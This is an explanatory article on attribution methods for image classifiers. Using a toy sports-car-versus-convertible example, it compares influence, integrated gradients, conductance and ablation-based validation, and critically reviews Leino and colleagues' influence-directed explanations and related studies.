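# How image classifiers tell similar classes apart: attributing the choice to internal features

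## How an image classifier chooses between classes, and what attribution measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks. The list can be long. ImageNet, a photograph collection used in much of the research on image classifiers, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Some of these classes differ only in a detail, as a sports car differs from a convertible or a beagle from an English foxhound. To separate such a pair, a network must rely on some difference between them. It learns which difference to use during training, without a programmer specifying it, as an automatic procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of the labels are correct.

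Attribution methods try to explain a network's output by assigning parts of it to the pixels of the image or to the network's internal components. One use is to work out why a classifier makes mistakes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a case where a widely used network reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their method attributed the cow label to the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

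### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network, the usual design in this literature, passes that grid through a stack of layers. Each layer has many filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the layer's input. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative totals with zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map. Filters in the next layer work on these feature maps instead of the pixels, so they can combine patterns that earlier filters detected. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, describe the usual progression, from textures and simple shapes in the lower layers to dog heads and bicycle wheels in the higher ones.

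A unit is one internal component of the network, either a single neuron or a whole feature map. Its activation is the value it takes on a given image. VGG-16, an older network that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 13 convolutional layers, and the last one alone has 512 feature maps.

At the top of the stack the network computes one raw number for each class, the logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

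$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and the ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_P / p_Q = e^{z_P - z_Q}$. If class P's logit is 5 higher than class Q's, P is about 148 times as probable as Q, whether the logits are 11 and 6 or 3 and −2. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

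This matters for similar classes because most of what raises one logit also raises the other. Wheels, headlights, a bonnet and a stretch of road all count about equally towards "sports car" and "convertible". *Linking in Style* (2024) examined the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, another standard network, and found that units with a large effect on one class can also have a large effect on others. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) found that some evidence in a similar network raises both the beagle and English foxhound logits, and partly cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

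### Why P rather than Q?

The full answer to "why did the network predict sports car?" is long, and most of it applies equally to convertibles. It is more useful to ask "why P rather than Q?", where P is the target class and Q is the comparison class, which some papers call the foil.

The distinction comes from the philosophy of explanation. *Why this and not that?* (2025) takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the idea that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should set the causes of P against the absence of corresponding causes of Q. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels an animal a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. The stripes explain why it chose zebra rather than horse, since horses also eat plants, but the diet explains why it chose zebra rather than tiger, since tigers also have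 stripes. The right explanation depends on the alternative class, even when the animal and the prediction stay the same.

An answer of this kind also doesn't fully explain P. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a teapot and a vase. "It has a spout" distinguishes the teapot from the vase but doesn't explain everything that makes a vessel a teapot.

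The natural quantity to explain is the margin, which is the logit of the target class P minus the logit of the comparison class Q. When the margin is positive, the network scores P higher than Q. Anything that contributes equally to both logits cancels out.

### Three units and two cars

A small example shows what changes when the margin replaces the single logit. Imagine a final layer with three units: one responds to wheels, one to hard tops and one to soft tops. On a particular photograph their activations are 4, 2 and 0. The logits are

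sports car = 2(wheel) + 1.5(hard top) − 0.5(soft top) = 8 + 3 − 0 = 11

convertible = 2(wheel) − 1(hard top) + 1.5(soft top) = 8 − 2 + 0 = 6

Subtracting the convertible logit from the sports car logit gives the margin:

margin = 0(wheel) + 2.5(hard top) − 2(soft top) = 5

| Unit | Activation | Contribution to sports car logit | Contribution to convertible logit | Contribution to margin | Influence on margin |
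|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard top | 2 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Soft top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The network chooses sports car over convertible because of the hard top, which supplies all 5 points of the margin between the two logits. The wheel unit contributes nothing to that margin, but it supplies 8 of the 11 points in the sports car logit. Someone who attributes only that logit will therefore wrongly conclude that the wheels are the main reason the network chose sports car over convertible.

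The wheel unit still matters for other comparisons. Suppose there is a third class, sofa, whose logit is 4 regardless of the three units' values. With the wheel unit working, the network gives "sports car" a probability of about 99%. If the wheel unit is set to zero, "sofa" wins with about 73%. The wheel unit therefore strongly favors "sports car" over "sofa", even though the margin between "sports car" and "convertible" is 5 in both cases.

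### Influence and attribution

The last column of the table holds a different quantity, called influence. It is a derivative that measures how fast an output changes when a unit's activation changes slightly. Researchers can compute it for any unit because the whole network is a single differentiable function from pixels to class scores, as the course notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe it. They can compute influence on one image or average it over many, as the influence-directed explanations method does.

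The soft-top unit has influence −2 on the margin. It contributes 0 here because the photograph has no soft top to activate it. Each point of activation would lower the margin by 2, and an activation above 2.5 would switch the network's choice to "convertible". Influence describes what would happen if the activation changed, while attribution, in the narrow sense, describes how much of the present output to credit to the unit.

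Ranking features by their influence on the output can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much of the output they account for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor with $100,000 in a fund that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 in one that returns 10 times the stake. The second fund has much more influence per dollar, so the next dollar should go there, but the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

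Confusing sensitivity with contribution has caused at least one dispute. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) describe a unit that turns an input of 1 into −1 and passes it straight to the output. The unit's influence is +1, and they call this sign incorrect because the output is −1. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) reply that influence measures sensitivity and need not add up to the output. By the definitions here, Leino and colleagues have the stronger case. The influence of +1 is correct because raising the unit's value raises the output, and it would be wrong only if reported as the unit's contribution, which is −1.

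Attribution in the narrow sense needs a baseline, because a unit's contribution can only be measured by comparison. In the car example the baseline was zero activation for every unit. For whole photographs it is often a black image. In a linear formula, each unit's contribution is its weight multiplied by the change in its activation from the baseline. Networks are not linear, so the derivative at the image itself can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so a method that relies on it attributes nothing to the input, even though the input alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

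Their remedy is integrated gradients. For a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula averages the influence of feature $i$ over every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the total change in feature $i$. For the flat function, the influence is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the input changed by 2, so the credit is 1, as it should be. The features can be pixels, or the activations of a hidden layer if $F$ is the part of the network above that layer.

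Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the credits sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. They are also linear, so the credit a unit gets for the margin equals its credit for the target logit minus its credit for the comparison logit, as in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the method is the only one of its kind to meet certain reasonable conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of conditions that do uniquely identify the method.

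None of this settles which baseline to use, and the choice can change the attributions. Suppose the baseline is an "average car" with wheel 4, hard top 1 and soft top 1. Its margin is 0.5, which leaves 4.5 points to explain. The hard top now gets 2.5 of them, and the soft top gets 2 because its activation fell from 1 to 0 and its influence is −2. The missing soft top now accounts for nearly half of the difference, although it got no credit when the baseline was zero.

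### Ablation and deletion curves

All these scores are calculated, and they can be wrong about what the network does. Researchers usually check them by ablation, which means removing a unit, a feature or a region of the image and measuring how the output changes. In the car example, setting the hard top unit to zero reduces the margin from 5 to 0, a tie, while setting the wheel unit to zero leaves it at 5.

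Dhamdhere and colleagues used ablation to compare several scores on 100 ImageNet photographs. They switched off filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the top class's logit. A filter's activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with that drop, compared with 0.487 for influence, 0.79 for conductance (their extension of integrated gradients to hidden units) and 0.92 for activation multiplied by its gradient. They warn that the test artificially favours the last score, because removing one filter at a time is nearly the same calculation. However, the design of the test is unlikely to explain why activation alone did so much worse than the other scores.

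A deletion curve extends the idea by plotting the output as features are removed one after another, starting with the one that has the highest attributed importance. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the version that most papers on heat maps use. They delete pixels and track the probability of the predicted class. They treat a steep early drop, which makes the area under the curve small, as the sign of a good attribution.

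How good an attribution looks can depend on whether the curve tracks the logit or the margin. If we rank the three car units by their contribution to the sports car logit and delete them in that order, the logit goes 11, 3, 0, 0, which makes the attribution look good. But the margin goes 5, 5, 0, 0, so deleting the top-ranked unit has no effect on the choice between the two cars.

It is also unclear what "removing" a pixel should mean, because a unit can be set to zero but a pixel must have some colour. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch on a plain background may lead a network to answer "balloon", and that blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the order of its two best attribution methods depended on what replaced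 the deleted regions. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the score may drop merely because the training data contained nothing like the damaged image. For this reason, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports deletion results only alongside a second test, of whether the heat map falls on the right part of the image. This seems right, because a deletion curve is decent evidence that some features matter more than others, but weak evidence for a small difference between two methods.

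### What an attribution may support

Three claims each need their own evidence: that a unit is active on sports cars, that the network uses this unit to recognise sports cars, and that the network recognises sports cars by their hard tops. Papers in this field often move from the first claim to the second, and then to the third.

A unit's activations show whether it is active on a class, but not whether it affects the choice. In the example, the wheel unit is the most active of the three on a sports car but does not affect the choice. Evidence is mixed on whether units that respond mostly to a single class matter more. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing the most class-selective units from a fully trained ResNet-50 hurts accuracy less than removing units at random. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes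 an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised such selectivity during training. The networks largely worked without it, and some performed better.

Zhou and colleagues removed a single unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts places into 365 classes. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 50.6% to 50.4%, because it is an average over all the classes.

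To show that a unit affects a particular choice, researchers have to change the unit and measure the effect on that choice. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this kind of experiment on a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. When they removed the 20 units, out of 512, that mattered most to "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the 20 units matter for recognizing ski resorts, but it does not show which of them separate a ski resort from a snowfield. The most important ones detect snow, mountains, trees and houses, and a snow detector that helps rule out bedrooms may not help with this harder distinction.

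Researchers need a test to show that a unit stands for a nameable property. Bau and colleagues marked where each unit was in the top 1% of its activations and compared those areas with the ones that a separate vision model labelled with each of 1,825 concepts, such as "airplane", "tree" and "head". The score is the area where the unit and the concept overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, and each unit is named after its highest-scoring concept. Their airplane unit scored only 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, even though the network's training data had no airplane label. The name is therefore a reasonable but loose summary of what the unit does. A unit that people call "hard top" might equally respond to an unbroken roofline or to glare on painted metal, and if every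 hard top in the test photographs has both, the overlap score can't show which of these the unit responds to.

### What a decision rule would add

Finding a unit that is active on sports cars, changes the margin and has a name that holds up under testing still does not give us a decision rule. A decision rule states which properties of an image, and in what combination, make the network choose one class over the other. The toy network's rule is to answer "sports car" rather than "convertible" when 2.5 times the hard top activation exceeds 2 times the soft top activation. This rule covers every photograph, including ones nobody has tried.

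The attributions for this one photograph, 0, 5 and 0, are consistent with many rules for computing the margin. For example, a network with a margin of 2.5(hard top), which doesn't use the soft top feature, would produce the same three numbers. The two networks would classify a car with hard top 2 and soft top 3 differently, perhaps one with a half-folded roof. The original network has a margin of −1 and chooses "convertible", while the other still has a margin of 5 and chooses "sports car".

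Credit is harder to assign when the margin depends on a combination of features. Suppose the margin equals the smaller of two units' activations, one for a hard top and one for a low body, so it is positive only when both are. Let the hard-top activation be 1 and the low-body activation 3. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the hard top, because its activation is the smaller one all along the path. Ablation gives each unit a score of 1, since removing either takes the margin to zero, so the scores add up to twice the actual margin. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the theory of cost sharing, gives each unit half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley–Shubik on the same function and concede that preferring one to the other is "somewhat subjective".

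You can't tell from any of these sets of numbers that the network needs both properties. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. They show that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of the five methods they studied gives credits that sum to the effect of removing a group of features for groups of every size. One number per feature cannot represent how features interact. Finding these interactions requires experiments that change several units together, across many images.

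## Sports car or convertible: the influence of internal units in VGG16

The toy network's hard-top unit has a counterpart in a real network, VGG16. Leino and colleagues looked for the feature map that most pushes VGG16 towards "sports car" over "convertible". In most of the photographs they show, that map picks out the top of the car. Their method, influence-directed explanations, is useful here because it can measure a unit's effect over a whole class of photographs, while many attribution methods deal with one photograph at a time. The evidence for the method in general is much stronger than the evidence for this finding about the roof.

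### Slice, quantity and distribution

*Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), a Carnegie Mellon dissertation on the same approach, splits the explanation of a model into two questions: which factors influenced the outcome, and what do those factors mean? The first question has a mathematical answer, which depends on where the user cuts the network, which output they choose to explain and which images they average over.

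Leino and colleagues call the cut a slice. It divides the network $f$ into a lower part $h$, which turns an image $x$ into activations $a = h(x)$, and an upper part $g$, which turns those activations into an output. So $f = g \circ h$ (apply $h$, then $g$). For the two cars, they cut VGG-16 at its eighth convolutional layer, conv4_1, which produces 512 feature maps, each a 28 by 28 grid of values.

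The quantity of interest is the output to explain. It must be a single number that varies smoothly with the activations. It can be the score for "sports car", or the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", which Leino and colleagues call a comparative quantity.

The distribution of interest, $P$, determines which images the measure averages over. If $P$ is a single photograph, the result is the ordinary derivative at that photograph. If $P$ covers all photographs of sports cars, the result describes what the network relies on for that class. If $P$ is the straight line of faded images between a baseline and a photograph, the measure resembles integrated gradients.

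The influence of unit $j$ is

$$\chi_j(f, P) = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_j}\right|_{a = h(x)} P(x)\, dx$$

The unit's influence over the distribution is the average of its influence on each photograph. For a sample of 1,000 sports cars, this means computing one derivative per photograph and taking the mean of all 1,000.

Averaging influence over a class can hide whether the network needs both properties. For example, the margin from the end of the last section equals the smaller of a hard-top activation and a low-body activation. On any one photograph, the smaller activation has influence 1 and the other has influence 0. If the hard-top activation is the smaller one in 70% of sports cars, the class averages are 0.7 and 0.3. A network that adds 0.7 of the hard-top activation to 0.3 of the low-body activation would have the same averages, even though it doesn't need both properties.

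### From a unit to a picture

A high influence score identifies a feature map by its number, but doesn't show what the map detects. To find that out, Leino and colleagues take derivatives again, this time of the unit with respect to the pixels, to measure each pixel's influence on the unit separately for each colour channel. They then scale the pixels of the original photograph by this influence, so pixels that don't affect the unit go dark and the part of the photograph that the unit responds to stays visible.

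At conv4_1, each position in a unit's feature map depends only on its receptive field, a patch of 60 by 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Such a patch can hold a wheel or a stretch of roof, but usually not a whole car. Pictures made from conv4_1 therefore tend to show separate parts, whereas a heat map computed directly from the pixels spreads over much of the object.

### Why the average derivative?

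Leino and colleagues list axioms that a measure of influence ought to satisfy, and prove that only their formula, the average derivative, satisfies them all.

Linear agreement requires that if a function is a weighted sum of its inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, then the influence of input $i$ is its weight $\alpha_i$. This excludes activation and activation multiplied by weight as scores, because both vary between photographs while the weight stays the same. It also excludes any score that drops the minus sign from a negative weight.

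Distributional marginality requires an input to have the same influence on two functions if both respond to it at the same rate on every image that the distribution covers, however differently they behave on other images. This requirement is needed because a network's behaviour on images unlike real ones is unpredictable. If the distribution consists of real photographs, the requirement rules out integrated gradients with a black baseline, which averages over darkened copies of the photographs.

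Distribution linearity means that a unit's influence over a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of its influences over each one, with the same weights as the mixture. If 30% of the photographs show red cars, a unit's influence over the whole set must be 0.3 times its influence over the red cars plus 0.7 times its influence over the rest. This rules out using the median or largest derivative as the measure of influence.

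The uniqueness proof first shows that influence at a single point must be the derivative. For example, at the point (3, 2), the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ changes at a rate of 2 as $x_1$ changes. The linear function $2x_1$ changes at the same rate, and by linear agreement $x_1$ has an influence of 2 on it. Distributional marginality then requires $x_1$ to have an influence of 2 on $f$ as well. The same argument works for any function at any point. Every distribution is a mixture of single points, so by distribution linearity the influence over a distribution is the average of the derivatives at its points.

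Two more axioms extend this to hidden units. Slice invariance requires that a unit's influence not depend on where we cut the network, as long as the unit computes the same thing and the output depends on it in the same way. This excludes, for example, dividing each unit's score by the total for its layer, because the total depends on which other units the cut exposes.

The last axiom, preprocessing, applies when the other inputs fully determine one input. We could then delete that input and have a hidden unit compute it. The axiom requires this unit to have the same influence as the input it replaced, so influence must be measured on the same scale for inputs and hidden units.

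To complete the proof, we cut the network so that it exposes only unit $j$ and the raw image. Slice invariance guarantees that the unit's score is the same as under the original cut. Preprocessing lets us treat the unit as another input, so the result for inputs applies.

The theorem does not show that sensitivity is the right thing to measure, because linear agreement already assumes it. The user still has to choose the slice, the quantity and the distribution. The scale of a unit also remains arbitrary, since doubling its activation and halving the weights that multiply it halves its influence without changing any prediction.

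### The roof

Leino and colleagues computed the influence of the feature maps at conv4_1 on the comparative quantity for the sports car and convertible classes. They then displayed the receptive field of the most influential map in several photographs that VGG-16 labels "sports car". In most of these photographs, the receptive field contains the top of the car.

In the version of the paper presented at the International Test Conference, Leino and colleagues also tried both kinds of quantity on a single photograph. The two most influential units for "sports car" alone pick out a wheel and the side of the car, while the units for "sports car" over "convertible" pick out the hard top. In the toy example, too, the wheel supplied most of the sports car logit but none of the margin. The network, layer and photograph stayed the same, so the shift from wheel to roof must come from the change of quantity.

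This is thin evidence that VGG-16 separates the classes by their roofs. Leino and colleagues show only a handful of pictures and say the map highlights the roof in "most" of them, without giving a count. They didn't switch the map off to see whether the margin falls. They also didn't test it on convertibles with the roof up, which would help show whether it responds to hard tops or to any roof. A map that responds to a long curved edge against the sky would also highlight the top of the car in most photographs, and one that responds to windscreens might too.

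### What the softmax does to the comparison

The comparative quantity is a difference between two softmax outputs, $p_P - p_Q$, whereas the margin is a difference between logits. The two always have the same sign, but their derivatives differ.

Suppose first that the network has only two classes, and write $m$ for the margin. Then $p_P = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$ and $p_Q = 1 - p_P$, so the comparative quantity is $2p_P - 1$. The derivative of $p_P$ with respect to $m$ is $p_P\,p_Q$, and the chain rule gives

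$$\frac{\partial (p_P - p_Q)}{\partial a_j} = 2\,p_P\,p_Q\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

The factor $2p_Pp_Q$ is the same for every unit on a single photograph, so it doesn't change their ranking. Across a class of photographs, it acts as a weight on each photograph. The weight is 0.5 at $p_P = 0.5$ and about 0.02 at $p_P = 0.99$, so a photograph on the boundary counts about 25 times as much as one with a confident prediction. If 10 photographs out of 100 have $p_P = 0.5$ and the other 90 have $p_P = 0.99$, the 10 carry about 74% of the total weight.

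This has some merit, because photographs near the boundary are the ones where a small change would flip the answer. But the result mainly describes those doubtful cars. A network might use the roof to sort the doubtful cars and the low body to recognise the obvious ones, in which case the low body would barely affect the average.

VGG-16 has 1,000 classes, which adds a second problem: evidence that the two cars share no longer cancels exactly. For a unit that raises both logits at the same rate $c$ and leaves all the others alone, the influence on the comparative quantity is

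$$c\,(p_P - p_Q)(1 - p_P - p_Q)$$

This is zero only if P and Q tie or together have all the probability. Suppose something else in the toy network's photograph, perhaps a leather seat in the foreground, raises the sofa logit from 4 to 11. The margin between the two cars is still 5, and the wheel's influence on it is still 0 and the hard top's 2.5. But the wheel's influence on the difference after softmax is 0.49, while the hard top's is only 0.38. The wheel ranks first because it raises "sports car" relative to "sofa", an effect unrelated to the choice between sports car and convertible.

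The roof pictures suggest that nothing so drastic happened with the real cars. Still, ImageNet has separate classes for car wheels, radiator grilles and racing cars, so some of the probability may well go to a third class. The method allows the margin to be used as the quantity of interest, which would avoid both problems.

### Removing units in order of influence

Most of the validation concerns single classes. Leino and colleagues drew deletion curves for five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the 4,096 units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They removed units in order of influence and, for comparison, pixels in the order given by integrated gradients. The output fell more steeply when they removed units.

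The comparison somewhat favors units over pixels because the horizontal axis shows the percentage of features removed. One percent of the layer is about 41 units, each of which draws on the whole image, while 1% of the image is about 500 scattered pixels. In an earlier version of the paper, Leino and colleagues ran the test on photographs of the handwritten digit 3 with a much smaller network, and the result was closer. Removing pixels made the output drop faster at first, but removing units gave an area under the curve about 8% smaller and brought the output to its floor four times sooner.

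A more informative comparison is between ranking the units separately for each photograph and using a single ranking for the whole class. For units in VGG-16, the two rankings give nearly the same curve, so the units that matter on average for a class also tend to matter in its individual photographs. For pixels, the class ranking does worse, as expected, because a car can be on the left of one photograph and on the right of another.

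An account of a general rule requires units to stay important across a class. But these curves measure the output for one class, not the difference between two similar classes, and they are for a layer well above conv4_1, which contains the roof map.

### Class experts

Leino and colleagues define an expert for a class as the original network with most of one layer switched off. To build one, they measured each unit's influence on the class's softmax output, averaged over photographs of the class. They kept the α units with the largest positive influence and the β units with the largest negative influence, and set the rest to zero. The expert is used only to decide whether an image belongs to the class, and the decision is yes when that class scores higher than all 999 others.

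They scored experts by recall, the share of the class's photographs that the expert finds, and by precision, the share of its yes answers that are right. They did the same for experts made from the units with the highest average activation. Precision was 1.0 in every case, and the recall figures in the conference version are these:

| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
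|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Experts chosen by influence outperform those chosen by activation in all five classes, and they can match the original network with as few as 1% of the layer's units. In the earlier version of Leino and colleagues' paper, every activation-based expert had a recall of 0. In the conference version, all five outperform the original network, but they need at least half of the layer's units to match it, and with about 1% of the units their recall is 0. This fits the low correlation that Dhamdhere and colleagues found between a filter's activation and the effect of removing it.

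For one class, the conference version reports results for every combination of α and β that Leino and colleagues tried. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. With the whole layer switched on, the network scores 0.685. With only the 16 most positive units it scores 0.759, and with 32 positive and 16 negative units it scores 0.881. It scores highest, 0.944, with 512 of each, which together make up a quarter of the layer.

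In the same grid, the score settles at 0.648 when an expert keeps hundreds of positive units and few negative ones. A classifier that answered yes to every image would get exactly this score if 71 of the 148 test images belonged to the class. The paper doesn't state the size of the test set, but the other scores in the grid also fit these numbers. If the numbers are right, the test for this class used only 77 images from the other 999 classes.

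A precision of 1.0 on a test of that size is weak evidence that an expert would be precise on a larger one. An expert that wrongly accepts 1% of other images would have a fair chance of making no mistakes on 77 of them. On ImageNet's full validation set, which has 50 photographs per class, it would accept about 500 images wrongly and at most 50 correctly.

Part of the gain in recall may also come from making the network more likely to predict "chainsaw" in general. A network that finds 14% of chainsaws and never wrongly reports one predicts that class too rarely. Adding a constant to the chainsaw logit would also raise recall, without identifying which units matter. Switching off most of the layer may have a similar effect, because it removes much of the evidence for competing classes. The experts that answer yes for every image suggest this. Leino and colleagues don't compare their experts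 with an original network whose logit has been adjusted in this way. They also chose α and β by trying many combinations and keeping the best, an advantage the original network didn't have.

Influence's lead over activation is more convincing, since both kinds of expert benefited from that search. It is good evidence that influence finds units the network uses to recognise a class.

The experts' results are much weaker evidence about sports cars and convertibles, because each expert separates one class from a mixture of unrelated ones. A unit that separates pelicans from park benches very well can be useless for separating them from another large white bird. Leino and colleagues didn't report a direct test, which would rank the units by their influence on the margin between the two classes, keep the top few, and check whether those still separate sports cars from convertibles.

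### Experts that disappear

One of their experiments, which appears only in the earlier version of the paper, involves two similar classes with a known difference. Leino and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scale runs from 1 (no symptoms) to 5. Grade 2 differs from grade 1 only in the presence of microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are too small to show up well in the pictures the method produces.

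The network found about 15% of the grade 2 cases, and they could extract an expert that found more. They then blurred all the images just enough to remove the microaneurysms and trained a second network on the blurred images. This network never predicted grade 2, and it labelled 95% of the true grade 2 cases as grade 1. No choice of influential units in this network produced an expert that found any grade 2 cases, even when they allowed precision to fall.

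This experiment is better designed than the car experiment because the medical definition fixes the difference between the classes in advance. It shows that the first network needed fine detail to recognise grade 2, but it doesn't quite show that the units in the first expert detect microaneurysms. Blurring removes every kind of fine detail, and a network that never learned a class has no expert for it. Feeding blurred images to the first network and observing those units would have been a more direct check.

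### Must the influences add up?

A few months after the first version of the paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance. It measures how much of the credit from integrated gradients flows through a given hidden unit. If $y$ is the unit's activation and $\alpha$ now marks the position on the path from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$, then

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

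The second form multiplies the unit's influence on the output by the change in the unit's activation at each small step along the path, then adds up the products. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared this with a version of influence that leaves out the change in activation and averages $\partial F/\partial y$ along the path.

With that extra factor, conductance satisfies completeness. By the chain rule, the products inside the integral add up to $dF/d\alpha$ over all the units in a layer, and the integral of $dF/d\alpha$ is $F(x) - F(x')$. Influence can't satisfy completeness, because it satisfies linear agreement and no measure can satisfy both. In the toy example, linear agreement gives the wheel, hard top and soft top scores of 0, 2.5 and −2, which add up to 0.5, but completeness requires them to add up to the margin, which is 5.

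Dhamdhere and colleagues report further evidence for conductance over influence. On the same 100 photographs, they removed filters from GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, in order of conductance, and the network changed its answer after an average of 3.7 filters. When they instead removed the top 10 filters by influence, it changed its answer on only 5 of the 100 photographs. On a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative, conductance had a correlation of 0.88 with the effect of removing a filter. Influence had a correlation of −0.43, which is worse than a random ranking would be expected to achieve.

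They also tried the measures on groups of classes, including five kinds of boat or ship. They picked the filters with the highest scores for any class in the group and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the boats and for five unrelated classes such as "meerkat" and "toaster":

| Filters kept | Boats: influence | Boats: conductance | Unrelated: influence | Unrelated: conductance |
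|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 88.1 |
| 10 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 94.1 |
| 15 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 96.4 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 94.1 |

Conductance does better than influence in almost every comparison, but its lead is much smaller on the similar classes. With 5 filters, it leads by 38 points on the unrelated classes and by less than 4 on the boats. With 15 filters, influence is ahead on the boats by about one photograph. A filter that scores highly for one kind of boat may well score highly for all of them, and neither measure corrects for that when applied to one class at a time.

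Leino and colleagues reply that they find the insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind". Besides the distinction between influence and attribution, they point to game theory, where the same choice arises in measuring voting power. Straffin analysed two voting power indices, one complete and one not, and found that the right one depends on how far the voters act independently. Leino and colleagues also object that the path from a black image to a photograph runs through images unlike any real one. They suspect that influence and attribution are useful for different purposes.

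The problem with this defence is that they validate influence, a measure of sensitivity, by switching units off. Setting a unit to zero is a large change, and its effect depends on how active the unit was, which influence doesn't take into account. This probably does limited harm in VGG16, because activations at these layers are never negative, so the ranking should be wrong more often about the size of a unit's effect than about its sign. The experts' success supports this. But a measure that includes the size of the activation, such as conductance, should better predict the effect of removing units, and neither group tested this by building experts from conductance.

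Likewise, the roof map's high influence doesn't measure how much of VGG-16's existing preference for "sports car" comes from that map.

### Later work by the same group

Several of the same researchers later built tools and methods on this work. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library for explaining deep networks. The researchers use it to check whether a model relies on features that suit its task. In their view, a model fails this test if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can fool it, so they compare explanations from networks trained with and without protection against such changes.

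*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the method to BERT, a language model. It uses a comparative quantity much like the one for cars, this time to explain why the model fills a gap in a sentence with "is" instead of "are". For the distribution of interest, the paper adopts the straight path of integrated gradients because of its provable properties. This formally respects distributional marginality, since the inputs along the path now make up the distribution, but it brings back the artificial inputs that the group objected to in 2018.

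*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) is the most relevant work on pairs of classes. It uses experts to correct networks that predict one class too often. It argues that training tends to give too much weight to many weak features, so the network favors a class if more of these features point to it than to the other. The correction keeps only the units in the last hidden layer with the strongest positive and negative influence. The number of each is chosen to reduce the bias as much as possible without lowering accuracy on the training data.

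One test used a VGG-16 trained to tell birds from frogs. Bias here means how far the network's share of predictions for one class exceeds that class's real share. The original network's bias was 1.8 percentage points. The expert cut it to 0.4, and accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.0%. On celebrity portraits labelled attractive or not, bias fell from 7.7 points to 0.2 and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

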